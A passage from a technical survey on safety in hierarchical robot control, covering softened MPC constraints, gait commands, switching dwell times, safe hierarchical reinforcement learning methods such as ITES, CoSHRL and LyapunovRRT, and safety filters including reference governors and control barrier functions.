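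*Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) explains that this penalty is exact if $\beta$ is large enough, meaning that the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. The paper's controller keeps the limits on the first input hard, because a motor cannot exceed its physical limits whatever the penalty.

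The difference appears when the original problem has no solution. After the lost step in the example, a softened MPC can return the plan that peaks at 6.8. This is the least bad plan available, but the solver reports an ordinary success. A supervisor that only checks whether the solver found a solution will not detect the violation, so it must also check the size of the penalty.

Softening the requirement that plans end in a safe set is riskier, because the system can lose its ability to stay safe before it violates any other constraint. If the MPC's reward for speed outweighs its penalty for missing the safe set, the car that needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s can come within 25 m of an obstacle at that speed without violating any position limit. A collision is then unavoidable. For this reason, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that a softened terminal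 constraint guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility. A high-level controller that can adjust the MPC's weights could cause this failure just by raising the weight on speed.

The designer cannot always solve this with a very large penalty. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) points out that the stability properties of existing softened controllers can deteriorate as the penalty grows, and proposes a design that avoids this deterioration.

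### When the command rewrites the constraints

A command can also change what the low level is allowed to do. In the four-legged robot with a learned gait, the high level decides which feet are on the ground, and the MPC of Yang and colleagues then chooses the force $F_i$ at each foot $i$ subject to

$$F_i^z=0\ \text{ in the air},\qquad F_{\min}\le F_i^z\le F_{\max}\ \text{ on the ground},\qquad |F_i^x|,\,|F_i^y|\le\mu F_i^z .$$

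The last condition keeps the feet from slipping. All three can hold while the robot falls.

In a trot with swing ratio $p$ and stepping frequency $f$, the two diagonal pairs of legs move half a cycle apart. If the first pair lifts off at the start of the cycle and the second halfway through, then for $p>0.5$ the second pair leaves the ground before the first has landed. All four feet are then in the air for

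$$t_{\text{air}}=\frac{p-0.5}{f}$$

seconds, twice per cycle. During that time, the robot is in free fall, and from rest it drops by $\tfrac12 g\,t_{\text{air}}^2$.

| Swing ratio $p$ | Frequency $f$ | Time in the air | Drop from rest | Average force needed on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 Hz | 25 ms | 3 mm | 1.25 × body weight |
| 0.6 | 1 Hz | 100 ms | 5 cm | 1.25 × body weight |
| 0.9 | 4 Hz | 100 ms | 5 cm | 5 × body weight |
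| 0.9 | 1 Hz | 400 ms | 0.8 m | 5 × body weight |

All four commands lie within the range the gait policy may choose from. The first is close to the learned fast gait and harmless. The last would drop the robot by more than its body length of about half a metre, so the robot would hit the ground long before its legs were due to land.

A robot could in principle jump high enough to stay up for 0.4 seconds, and the last column shows what this would take. Averaged over a cycle, the upward force must equal the robot's weight, but the feet are on the ground for only $2(1-p)$ of the cycle. At $p=0.9$ this is a fifth, so the legs must push with five times the robot's weight, or about 740 N for a 15 kg robot. If $F_{\max}$ is too low for that, the robot sinks, but the MPC still has a valid solution at every step. While all the feet are in the air, that solution is zero force at every foot.

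The policy sends a new command every 50 ms, so it can correct a bad one when a robot that starts from rest has fallen only 1.2 cm. A full 0.4-second flight takes about eight bad commands in a row. But the permitted frequencies extend down to almost zero, so the range of commands does not limit how long a flight can last.

Unlike in the case of the jumping target, recursive feasibility holds here, but it doesn't rule out a fall because none of the constraints forbids one. If the designer added a minimum body height, the MPC would sometimes have no solution in mid-air, and the designer would again have to choose between a backup controller and a softened constraint.

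Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control*, state the missing assumption explicitly. Their learned high level makes discrete choices, such as when a Formula 1 car should stop for new tyres, and an MPC manages the car's energy. They prove recursive feasibility on the condition that, for every allowed state $x$ and every discrete choice $d$, some continuous input $u$ keeps the next state allowed:

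$$\forall x\in\mathcal C,\ \forall d,\ \exists u:\quad f(x,u,d)\in\mathcal C .$$

Their proof also requires that the discrete choices do not affect which states can reach the MPC's terminal set. Pit stops meet the first condition because they affect performance but never prevent the MPC from respecting the energy limits. Wüthrich and colleagues note that the condition can fail if a choice disables an actuator the system needs to meet its constraints, as lifting a leg does. If the robot's body is just above its minimum height and sinking, a command that lifts all four feet leaves no force to stop the body from sinking below that height.

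Commands that set a safety margin can cause problems by making it too large or too small. Suppose a robot is 0.7 m from an obstacle and the high level raises the required clearance from 0.5 m to 1 m. The current state now violates the constraint, so a hard-constrained MPC has no solution. If the high level instead lowers the clearance to 0.1 m, the MPC still has a solution, but it may violate the constraint the designer intended while meeting the new one.

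### When a command lasts too long

Suppose a vehicle is 3 m from a wall, travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs $v^2/2a=2$ m to stop, so it is in the safe set with 1 m to spare. Its high-level controller, which makes one decision per second, now tells it to hold its speed. By the next decision, the vehicle has travelled 2 m and is 1 m from the wall. It still needs 2 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

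The low level did what it was told, and the state was safe when the command went out. But a safe set only guarantees that *some* available action keeps the system safe at each step. By committing the vehicle to a constant speed for a whole second, the command rules that action out. To hold a speed $v$ for a time $T$ and still be able to stop, the vehicle needs a distance of at least

$$vT+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

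which is 4 m here. From 3 m away, it can hold its speed for at most half a second.

Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what the controller does after reaching it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states from which a particular policy will keep satisfying them. At 3 m from the wall, a policy that can brake after a tenth of a second may be safe, while an otherwise identical policy that decides once per second is not.

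This failure occurs only if the low-level controller follows its commands faithfully, as a simple speed controller with no information about the wall would. An MPC that treats the commanded speed as a preference and the wall as a hard constraint would brake in time, provided its plans have to end in a safe set.

### When the destination is safe but the route is not

A low-level controller can keep a robot arm's joint angle and speed within limits and still hit an obstacle when the high level commands a move between two safe positions. Suppose a 1 m arm with a single joint hangs from a mount 0.9 m above a table. When the arm points 45° downwards to the left or right, its tip is about 19 cm above the table, so both positions are safe. If the high level commands a move from one side to the other and the joint controller takes the direct route, the arm hits the table because it would have to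 pass through the vertical, where it needs 1 m of height.

The low level's guarantee of a safe arrival depends on its route staying inside the allowed set. Checking the subgoal alone cannot confirm this, because the same subgoal may be safe from one starting state and unsafe from another, so the check must include the starting state too. Lunardi and colleagues define the backward reachable set $\mathcal B_M(\mathcal A)$ as all the states from which the system can reach a set $\mathcal A$ of acceptable end states in $M$ steps without leaving the allowed set. A subgoal that lasts for $k$ steps can be safe only if the current state belongs to $\mathcal B_k(\mathcal A)$, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of states that count as reaching the subgoal.

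That condition is necessary but not sufficient. The low level may not take a safe route even when one exists, particularly if it learned from a reward for closeness to the subgoal. Suppose a walking robot is 2 m in front of the middle of a 6 m wall, and its subgoal is 2 m behind the wall. The route around either end is about 7.2 m long. At the corner, the robot would still be 3.6 m from the subgoal, whereas at the face of the wall it would be only 2 m away. If the robot can walk only 4 m before the subgoal expires, it earns more reward by walking up to the wall and staying there than by heading around it.

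A subgoal can also be incomplete. If it specifies only a position, the low-level controller may reach it at any speed. The vehicle above can safely stand still 1 m from the wall but can't safely pass through that point at 2 m/s.

*Data-Driven Strategies for Hierarchical Predictive Control in Unknown Environments* (Vallon and Borrelli, 2021) addresses both problems. From earlier tasks, its high level learns where the system should be a few steps later. This target region is defined by only a few quantities, such as a racing car's distance from the centre of the track. Before the MPC uses the region, the method restricts the remaining quantities, such as speed, so that the full state lies in a known safe set. The MPC then searches for a route that satisfies the constraints at every step. If there is none, it discards the target and tries targets from earlier steps. If none of those works, a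 separate safety controller takes over.

The method's safety proof assumes that the designer already has this safety controller and its safe set. Vallon and Borrelli also let the designer relax the restriction on the remaining quantities. At the most permissive setting, a target may include any state that meets the constraints at that moment, so the car could again arrive in the right place at a speed from which it cannot recover.

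### When switching itself causes instability

High-level controllers that choose a skill or a gait switch between low-level controllers, and each of these may come with its own proof of stability. Switching between them can still make errors grow. A standard kind of example uses two errors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two controllers:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

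At each step, controller $A$ halves both errors but also adds twice the second error to the first. Controller $B$ also halves both errors, but adds twice the first error to the second. Either controller alone eventually brings both errors to zero. The table starts from $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$.

| Step | $A$ only | $A$ and $B$ in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
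| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.13) | (9, 2.13) |
| 4 | (1, 0.06) | (4.5, 19.1) |

Each controller temporarily enlarges one error while it shrinks the other. If the high level switches at every step, each controller acts on the error that has just grown, and the total increases more than fourfold every two steps. The stability proof for $A$ applies only if $A$ remains active, so it does not cover this switching.

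The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, a number of steps for which each controller must remain active before the next switch. For stable linear systems that share a resting point, a long enough dwell time always exists, according to a theorem in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). To calculate one, suppose that under each controller the size of the error after $t$ steps is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times its initial size, with $\rho<1$. The factor $\kappa$ covers the temporary growth. The error is sure to shrink between switches if $\kappa\rho^\tau<1$, or

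$$\tau>\frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)} .$$

In the example, $\rho=0.7$ and $\kappa=4.41$ are valid, so $\tau$ must exceed 4.2 steps. A dwell time of five steps is enough, but if the controllers alternate every four steps, the errors still grow by just under 1% per full cycle.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) uses this formula in a system that learns which controller to choose. Its learning rule makes frequent switching less likely but doesn't prevent it, so a separate filter enforces the dwell time regardless of which controller the rule chooses.

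A high-level controller that works from delayed measurements has to switch less often than one with immediate access to the state. In a simulation in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), theory predicted that the system would be stable if it switched no more than once every 1.30 seconds on average, and the observed boundary was close to 1.2 seconds. Adding a delay to the simulation increased the dwell time (the average time between switches) needed for stability.

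A minimum dwell time can also conflict with the need to react quickly. The vehicle near the wall can safely hold its speed for only half a second, so a rule that made it do so for 1.3 seconds would cause a crash. The designer would need an exception for emergencies and then have to show that these exceptions cannot occur too often.

A long dwell time ensures stability, but the system can still exceed its limits before it settles. Controller $A$ alone raises the first error from 0 to 2 before reducing it, so it would violate a limit of 1.5 even without switching. The theorem for linear systems also doesn't directly apply to a walking robot, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands. Yang and colleagues limit their gait policy to 20 commands per second to avoid abrupt gait changes, which is sensible but is not a dwell-time guarantee. At four steps per second, the gait command can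 change five times within one leg cycle.

Learning during operation is also a form of switching, because every update replaces one policy with another. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that a sequence of policies may be unsafe even if each policy is safe and stable. Verifying each update separately therefore doesn't guarantee a stable system.

### Why training rarely reveals these failures

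Each of these failures requires a particular command in a particular state. The vehicle can safely hold its speed almost anywhere except near the wall, and the new target in the MPC example would have been harmless if the system had been moving slowly. A learner can try every command and visit every region of the state space but still rarely try the dangerous combinations.

Training conditions may exclude some combinations. When Yang and colleagues trained their gait policy, the desired speed never changed by more than 0.002 m/s from one MPC solution to the next, but an order to stop from full speed changes it by 2.5 m/s at once.

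Training also yields little data about failures. If an episode ends when the robot falls, it contains at most a few moments of falling among hundreds of normal steps. As the policy improves, the robot falls less often, which leaves even fewer examples. The cause of a fall may also lie several commands back. *BAT* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to switch between two whole-body controllers, notes that the consequences of a choice can be delayed and depend on how the robot's state develops. The paper considers it impractical to cover every case in training or to learn when to switch using rewards alone.

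Even when training includes these failures, they barely change the average score. Suppose one command in 10,000 makes a robot fall, the robot receives 20 commands per second, and each episode lasts 20 seconds. About 4% of episodes end in a fall. If the falls occur at random times, each removes about half of an episode's reward on average, so the average score drops by only about 2%. A policy with this fault would score higher than a safe one that was 3% worse at everything else, even though the robot would fall about once every eight minutes in continuous use.

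## Should safety be learned at the high level, the low level or both?

A hierarchical system usually needs safety training at both levels, unless the high level can estimate how dangerous the whole path to each subgoal will be. A high level that checks only the subgoal misses violations on the way there, and a low level that learns to avoid danger can predict only a few steps ahead. The evidence comes from a handful of methods tested in simulation, and none has a proof that the robot itself stays safe.

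### How ITES trains both levels

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES ("Imagine To Ensure Safety") on the ant maze. ITES builds on HRAC, a hierarchical method without safety constraints that trains the high level to choose subgoals about $k$ steps away ($k$ is 20 in the maze). ITES adds three learned parts, two for the high level and one for the low level.

The first part is a cost model $C(g,s)$, a neural network that estimates the probability that subgoal $g$ is a safe place, given the current state $s$. It learns from a balanced mix of safe and unsafe past states. In the maze, the ant receives its own coordinates but no information about the walls, so the cost model has to learn which places in that particular maze are dangerous.

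Gorbov and colleagues found that the cost model alone was not enough. The high level could learn to choose safe places that the low level could not reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. The cost model gives such a point a good score because the point itself is safe.

They therefore added a cost critic, $Q_c(s,g)$, which estimates the total discounted cost from now until the end of the episode if the high level sends subgoal $g$. It learns from the costs that the ant actually incurs while it pursues each subgoal. If the ant keeps walking too close to a wall on its way to a point behind it, the estimated cost of that subgoal rises. The high level then minimises

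$$L^h=-Q^h(s,g)+\beta_{\text{adj}}L_{\text{adj}}(s,g)-\beta^h C(g,s)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,g),$$

where $Q^h$ is the expected task reward and $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalises subgoals that are too far away. ITES adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to the budget during training, but the designer sets both $\beta$ weights by hand.

The low level learns from imagined journeys. A world model, which averages the predictions of several neural networks, predicts the next state from the current state and action. During training, ITES picks a random number of steps $n$ between 1 and $k-1$, simulates the low level for that long, and asks the cost model whether the resulting state $s_n$ is safe. The low level minimises

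$$L^l=-Q^l(s,a,g)-\beta^l C(\phi(s_n),s),$$

where $Q^l$ is its expected reward for approaching the subgoal. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the costs of all the imagined states, but training became less stable and the results less safe.

Over many samples, the single random step measures the average safety of the imagined journey, which can hide a short violation. With $k=20$, a route that is certainly unsafe at one of the 19 possible steps and certainly safe at the others loses only about 5% (1/19) of the maximum score.

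The cost model also needs time to learn. After the 30,000 random steps that ITES collects before the main training, the model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. It needed about 500,000 training steps to become competent. ITES therefore offers little protection early in training, although its stated purpose is safe exploration.

### Results against the budgets

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with "flat" methods, which have a single policy and no subgoals. They used two mazes and a task in which a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target. In the pushing task, the cost is the number of steps the object spends in a danger zone, out of at most 100 per episode.

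| Task | Budget | Average cost of ITES | Success rate of ITES | Highest success rate of a flat method (its cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 88% | 38% (83.6) |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 183 ± 16.5 | 35% | 5% (154) |
| Pushing task | 25 | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 42% | 5% (54.7) |

ITES stayed within all three cost budgets on average and reached the goal far more often than any flat method. Some flat methods had lower costs, such as those whose ant mostly stood still in the C-shaped maze. In the pushing task, the flat method SafeDreamer had an average cost of only 6.7 but never succeeded.

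At least one run in the C-shaped maze went over budget, if the figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation across the five training runs. Costs cannot be negative, so if all five runs had stayed within the budget of 25, an average of 15.2 would rule out a standard deviation above 14. In one version of the paper, Gorbov and colleagues claim that ITES met the budget consistently across runs. In the abstract of the journal version, they claim only that average costs stayed below the budgets, which is the claim the numbers support.

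Comparing ITES with the flat methods is a poor test of its safety components because the flat methods have no hierarchy. Plain HRAC and HRAC-LAG, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's high level, are fairer comparisons. In the C-shaped maze, ITES, HRAC and HRAC-LAG all succeeded in about 90% of episodes, and Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES reduced cost violations by 42%. The hierarchy therefore seems to explain most of the high success rate there, while the cost and world models mainly make the behaviour safer.

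The advantage over flat methods is smaller on short tasks. In a benchmark where a simulated car drives to nearby goals with a cost limit of 40, ITES had a reward of 18.3 and a cost of 21.7. The best flat method, FOCOPS, had a reward of 15.2 and a cost of 31.7, although its cost varied widely between runs. SafeDreamer had a reward of 6.6 and no cost. Gorbov and colleagues consider this too conservative because the limit allows a cost of up to 40, but an engineer who wants no violations might prefer it.

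### Removing safety from one level

To find out which level matters more, Gorbov and colleagues removed the safety training from each level in turn in the C-shaped maze. Removing it from the low level made safety costs more variable, because the ant could violate the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. Costs were substantially higher when the high level lacked safety training. A low level given an unsafe subgoal cannot both reach it and stay safe, which would explain the increase.

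A second test removed the high level and trained a flat policy with imagined journeys. The flat policy was much less safe than ITES in a simple navigation task, because the imagined journeys covered only ten steps and the world model became unreliable beyond that. In ITES, each subgoal in this task is also about ten steps away, so the world model can cover most of the journey to it, and the cost critic accounts for what happens later.

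These tests support training both levels, but each used only one task and five training runs. The results also depend on how ITES divides the work. Its cost model evaluates a destination, so the low level has to make the route safe.

Safe HIRO (Roza et al., 2022) relies more heavily on the low level. It learns subgoals without checking that they are safe and adds a safety layer below them. Training this layer requires a differentiable cost function, such as one based on the distance to a wall, because a cost that is 1 in a danger zone and 0 elsewhere provides no gradient to learn from.

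Gorbov and colleagues compared Safe HIRO with ITES in a simulation where a car has to drive fast between two walls. Safe HIRO earned a reward of 216, compared with 750 for ITES. It was more cautious, scoring −480 against −229 on the benchmark's own safety measure, which depends on speed and distance to the walls and is lower for safer driving. ITES also stayed out of the danger zone in this test, so the extra caution may not have prevented any violations. The comparison covers a single task and was run by the developers of a competing method, and it doesn't show how safe either system is elsewhere.

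### When the high level estimates the whole journey

A high level can account for dangerous routes even if the low level ignores safety. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) proposed CoSHRL, in which the low level learns only to take the shortest route between nearby points. The system also learns a probability distribution over the cost of each short trip. This cost is counted along the whole route, so a trip to a safe destination has a high expected cost if the route is dangerous.

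The high level in CoSHRL is a search algorithm. It grows a tree of randomly chosen points outwards from the start and replaces connections when it finds shorter ones. Before it adds a trip to the tree, it checks that the path so far satisfies

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1+C_2+\dots+C_m)\ \le\ K,$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th trip and $K$ is the limit. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it is the average over the worst tenth.

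CoSHRL uses $K$ only in the search, so users can change the limit without retraining. In ITES, the budget affects how the high level learns, so a new budget generally requires new training. CoSHRL therefore has a practical advantage when the limit needs to change, for example if a robot should be more careful when people are nearby.

Lu and colleagues prove that every path the search returns meets the limit, and that the search approaches the best such path as it samples more points. The theorem covers the search algorithm and assumes that the learned distances and costs are correct. In their experiments, where these estimates contained errors, the robot sometimes exceeded the limit. In a maze where each step in a hazard had a cost of 1, the robot reached the goal in nearly every run, but it exceeded limits of 4, 7 and 10 in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs respectively. In a maze that it navigated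 from camera images, it entered the hazard in 2% of runs even with a limit of zero.

Lu and colleagues also tested random costs, where each step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. They set the limit at $K=10$ and compared their method with SORB, a similar method without safety constraints.

| Method | Average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ | Runs with a cost above 10 | Average path length |
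|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, $\alpha=0.9$ | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, $\alpha=0.5$ | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, $\alpha=0.1$ | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | – | 30.5% | 53.0 |

The stricter settings reduced the number of high-cost runs and made the path less than 2% longer. But under the strictest setting, the cost averaged 12.11 in the worst tenth of runs, above the limit of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the system's approximation of the cost distribution, which cuts off rare, very high costs. The worst tenth of 100 runs is only ten runs, so the size of the overshoot is uncertain. Even a system that met this limit exactly could exceed a cost of 10 in almost a tenth of its runs.

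The search has another weakness, which matters whenever one cause can affect several trips. To find the distribution of the total cost, it combines the distributions of the individual trips as if they were independent. Suppose a path has two trips, each with a 10% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise no cost. If the trips are independent, both go wrong in 1% of cases and exactly one does in 18%. The worst tenth of cases then has an average cost of

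$$\frac{0.01\times20+0.09\times10}{0.1}=11.$$

If the cause is ice across the whole area, both trips go wrong in the same 10% of cases, and the average over the worst tenth of cases is 20. With a limit of 15, the search would accept this path even though its estimate for each trip is correct.

### Planning above a predictable low level

Another approach trains the low level to move predictably and leaves obstacle avoidance to a planner. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained a low-level controller in an empty environment, where it learned only to reach a given point. At the same time, they trained a second network to act as its Lyapunov function $V$. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

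This property limits where the robot can go. If $V=5$ now, it will be below 5 at every later step, so the robot cannot leave the region where $V\le 5$. The method, which later papers call LyapunovRRT, uses this region in four steps:

1. A planner finds a path around the hazards.
2. For possible targets along the path, a monitor looks up the radius of a circle that should contain the region that the robot can reach.
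3. The monitor discards targets whose circle touches a hazard.
4. Of the remaining targets, it sends the one with the largest circle to the low level, and repeats the search at the next step.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots at three levels of difficulty, with 100 episodes for each combination. The robots entered a hazard in 0–8% of episodes and reached the goal in 92–100%. With the same planner but a controller trained to avoid hazards through a reward penalty, they entered a hazard in 8–98% of episodes.

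A planner alone can make a robot less safe. At medium difficulty, a four-legged robot trained with a constrained method entered a hazard in 6% of episodes without the planner and 53% with the planner's waypoints. It never reached the goal in either case. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022) had warned in *HiSaRL*, an earlier version of the approach, that a safe plan does not make the whole system safe. In simulations that included lane changes and a sweeping robot, they reported fewer violations with a learned Lyapunov function than with a simple hierarchy. Their function also helped the planner choose its path.

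These are measurements, even though Lyapunov functions are a standard tool for proofs. A proof would require the conditions to hold in every relevant state. Xiong and colleagues checked 100,000 sampled steps for each robot, and the conditions held in 97.1% to 99.7% of them. For the four-legged robot they held in 97.6%, so the conditions would fail at about 12 steps in a journey of 500. The paper's theorem shows only that rounding up to the next entry in the lookup table never makes a circle too small. The entries come from a numerical search that may miss the farthest point of the region.

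The results may also depend strongly on the setting. Gorbov and Panov compared LyapunovRRT with their own method, SG-Safe, which appears to be the successor to SPEIS. On the POLAMP benchmark, LyapunovRRT reached the goal in 34% of episodes and collided in 51%, although it had full information about the environment. SG-Safe reached the goal in 90% and collided in 3%. SG-Safe needs no planning during operation, whereas LyapunovRRT took about 10 to 30 seconds per episode. On Safety Gym, a common set of simulated navigation tasks, SG-Safe succeeded in 87% of episodes and collided in 3%.

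Researchers often get better results from their own method than from a competitor's, so the gap may overstate the real difference between the methods. But the rise in violations from at most 8% to 51% shows that a measured failure rate can be a poor guide to a new environment. The same caution applies to the measurements for SG-Safe.

### What a hierarchy gains and what it adds

The best argument for a hierarchy is that each level predicts fewer steps. A 500-step episode in the ant maze contains 25 subgoals, so the high level's cost critic predicts costs over at most 25 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a cost at the last subgoal keeps about 79% of its value. If a flat policy applied the same factor at each of the 500 steps, a cost at the end would keep less than 1%. Prediction errors also compound over fewer steps. If each imagined step increased the error by 10%, the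 error would grow about sevenfold over 20 steps but more than a hundredfold over 50.

A hierarchy, however, has more parts that can fail. ITES depends on two policies, their reward estimates, a cost critic, a cost model, a world model and a network that estimates distances. An error in the cost model affects both levels, because both use it to assess safety. The cost critic learns from stored experience while the low level is still changing, so some of the costs in its data come from an older low level that behaved differently.

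Designers also have to balance these parts by hand. Gorbov and colleagues set the weight on safe subgoals to 800 for the maze and 10 for the short navigation tasks. They set the low level's safety weight to 6 for the maze and 0.001 for the short tasks. These differences partly reflect the scale of the rewards, but they also suggest that a new task may need considerable tuning before the method is safe.

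Dividing a budget between two learned levels is harder still. According to Lu and colleagues, the levels would ideally share a single cost budget. The high level would set a limit for each trip and keep the total within the budget, and the low level would behave well under any limit it received. They considered this unachievable with the constrained learning methods available at the time, so CoSHRL enforces the limit only in its search. ITES avoids the problem by giving the low level a fixed safety weight instead of a budget, but its low level is therefore no more careful after 24 unsafe steps than after none. Its high level doesn't adjust either, because the cost critic estimates only future costs and the policy doesn't receive the number of unsafe steps so far.

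Even a perfectly divided budget would not guarantee safety at every step. In the pushing task, ITES used only about half of its budget, yet the object spent about 13 steps of an episode in the danger zone.

Enforcing a limit at every step requires a test that works in every state. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit constraints, which a system can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which it must learn to test. The cost model in ITES is a learned test. To support a pointwise guarantee, it would have to be right about every state the robot reaches, including those rarely or never encountered in training.

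## Can a check on each command guarantee safety whatever the high level has learned?

A check on each command can guarantee safety if it can predict where each command will lead and always has a safe alternative. The guarantee then depends only on the check, not on how the high level was trained or tuned. Both conditions are hard to meet outside simple examples. Recent hierarchical systems with such checks fail much less often in simulation than systems without them, but their failure rate still seems to depend on the high level.

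### The safety argument

A safety filter needs a safe set $\mathcal S$ and a fallback, a simple controller that can take over in any state in $\mathcal S$, keep the system within its constraints, and return it to $\mathcal S$ by the next decision. For each command $g$, the filter predicts what the low level will do. If the predicted path stays in the allowed set $\mathcal C$ and ends in $\mathcal S$, the filter accepts the command. Otherwise it runs the fallback until the next decision.

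A system that starts in $\mathcal S$ is therefore in $\mathcal S$ at every later decision and stays in $\mathcal C$ between decisions. This holds for any sequence of commands, including random or deliberately harmful ones.

In the braking example, the vehicle is 3 m from a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and receives one command per second. Without a filter, the command to hold its speed made a crash unavoidable. A filter predicts this, so it rejects the command and brakes for one second, which leaves the vehicle 1.5 m from the wall at 1 m/s, with a stopping distance of 0.5 m. If the high level repeats the command, the filter accepts it, because the vehicle will end up 0.5 m from the wall and can still stop in time. If the command comes a third time, the filter brakes again, and the vehicle stops just as it reaches the wall.

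A simpler filter that checked only the predicted position would have accepted the first command, because the vehicle would still be 1 m from the wall a second later.

The filter can be less restrictive if it acts more often than the high level. A filter that acts once per second can let the vehicle hold 2 m/s only when the wall is at least 4 m away, while one that acts every tenth of a second can allow that speed until the wall is 2.2 m away. This is a good reason to put the filter close to the low level, even when the aim is to guard against bad commands.

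### Filters that change the target

A reference governor sits above an existing low-level controller and moves the target towards the high level's command only as far as is safe. If $g_t$ is the new command and $\bar g_{t-1}$ the target currently in use, the governor sets

$$\bar g_t=\bar g_{t-1}+\kappa_t\,(g_t-\bar g_{t-1}),\qquad 0\le\kappa_t\le1,$$

with the largest $\kappa_t$ for which the system would stay within its constraints if the target never changed again. The fallback is $\kappa_t=0$, which keeps the old target. This is always possible because the governor has already established that the old target is safe to keep.

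Suppose a positioning system starts at rest at 0 m, must not pass 10 m, and overshoots every move from rest by 10%. A command to go to 9.5 m would take it to 10.45 m. The governor first sends a target of 9.09 m, so the system peaks just under 10 m. Once the system has settled at 9.09 m, the governor can send the full 9.5 m, since the remaining move overshoots by only 4 cm.

The designer doesn't need to change the low-level controller, but does need a model of how the system responds under it. The commands must also be safe to hold indefinitely. Holding a position in front of a wall is safe, but holding any speed towards the wall eventually leads to a crash. A governor for speed commands would therefore have to keep the vehicle at rest, however far away the wall was.

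The tracking MPC of Limon and colleagues builds a similar safeguard into the low level. Its artificial target is a resting point $x_a$, with an input $u_a$ that holds the system there, and the MPC chooses both along with the planned inputs:

$$\min_{u,\,x_a,\,u_a}\ \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\Big(\lVert x_j-x_a\rVert_Q^2+\lVert u_j-u_a\rVert_R^2\Big)+\lVert x_a-g\rVert_T^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j),\quad x_j\in\mathcal C,\quad u_j\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N=x_a=f(x_a,u_a).$$

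Here $\mathcal U$ contains the inputs the actuators can deliver, and $Q$, $R$ and $T$ are weights. As before, a bad command $g$ can't make the problem infeasible, because $g$ appears only in the cost. Unlike a governor, the MPC replans the motion as well as the target, so it can often respond faster.

### Filters that change the action

A predictive safety filter uses the same kind of planning but has no goal of its own. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, look for the smallest change to a requested action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that still leaves a safe way out:

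$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j),\quad x_j\in\mathcal C,\quad u_j\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S .$$

If the requested action can start a plan that ends in $\mathcal S$, the filter leaves the action unchanged. The rest of the plan serves as the fallback. Because the filter computes this plan while running, $\mathcal S$ can be small and simple. For the vehicle, $\mathcal S$ could contain only the states in which the vehicle stands still in front of the wall.

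The change can be much smaller than full braking. If the filter chooses one acceleration for the next second and can brake freely afterwards, it only has to decelerate the vehicle at 0.44 m/s². After that second, the vehicle is moving at 1.56 m/s and is 1.22 m from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop. A command filter can work the same way if it searches for the command closest to $g$ that still leaves a safe plan.

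Control barrier functions avoid planning ahead. The designer supplies a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter then limits how fast $b$ may fall:

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \lVert a-a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,b(s),$$

where the state changes at the rate $f(s)+G(s)a$ and $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible actions. As $b$ approaches zero, its permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so $b$ never becomes negative. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

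For the vehicle, a suitable function is the distance to spare after braking, $b=d-v^2/2$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. The condition on the acceleration $u$ becomes

$$u\ \le\ -1+\alpha\,\frac{b}{v}.$$

At 3 m and 2 m/s, $b$ is 1 m. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the vehicle must start to brake at 0.5 m/s². With $\alpha=2$, it may still hold its speed, although it will have to brake harder later. The condition never requires more than 1 m/s² of braking because $b$ already accounts for the stopping distance, so the program always has a solution. Such a function is much harder to find for more complex machines.

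### Barrier functions in simulated traffic

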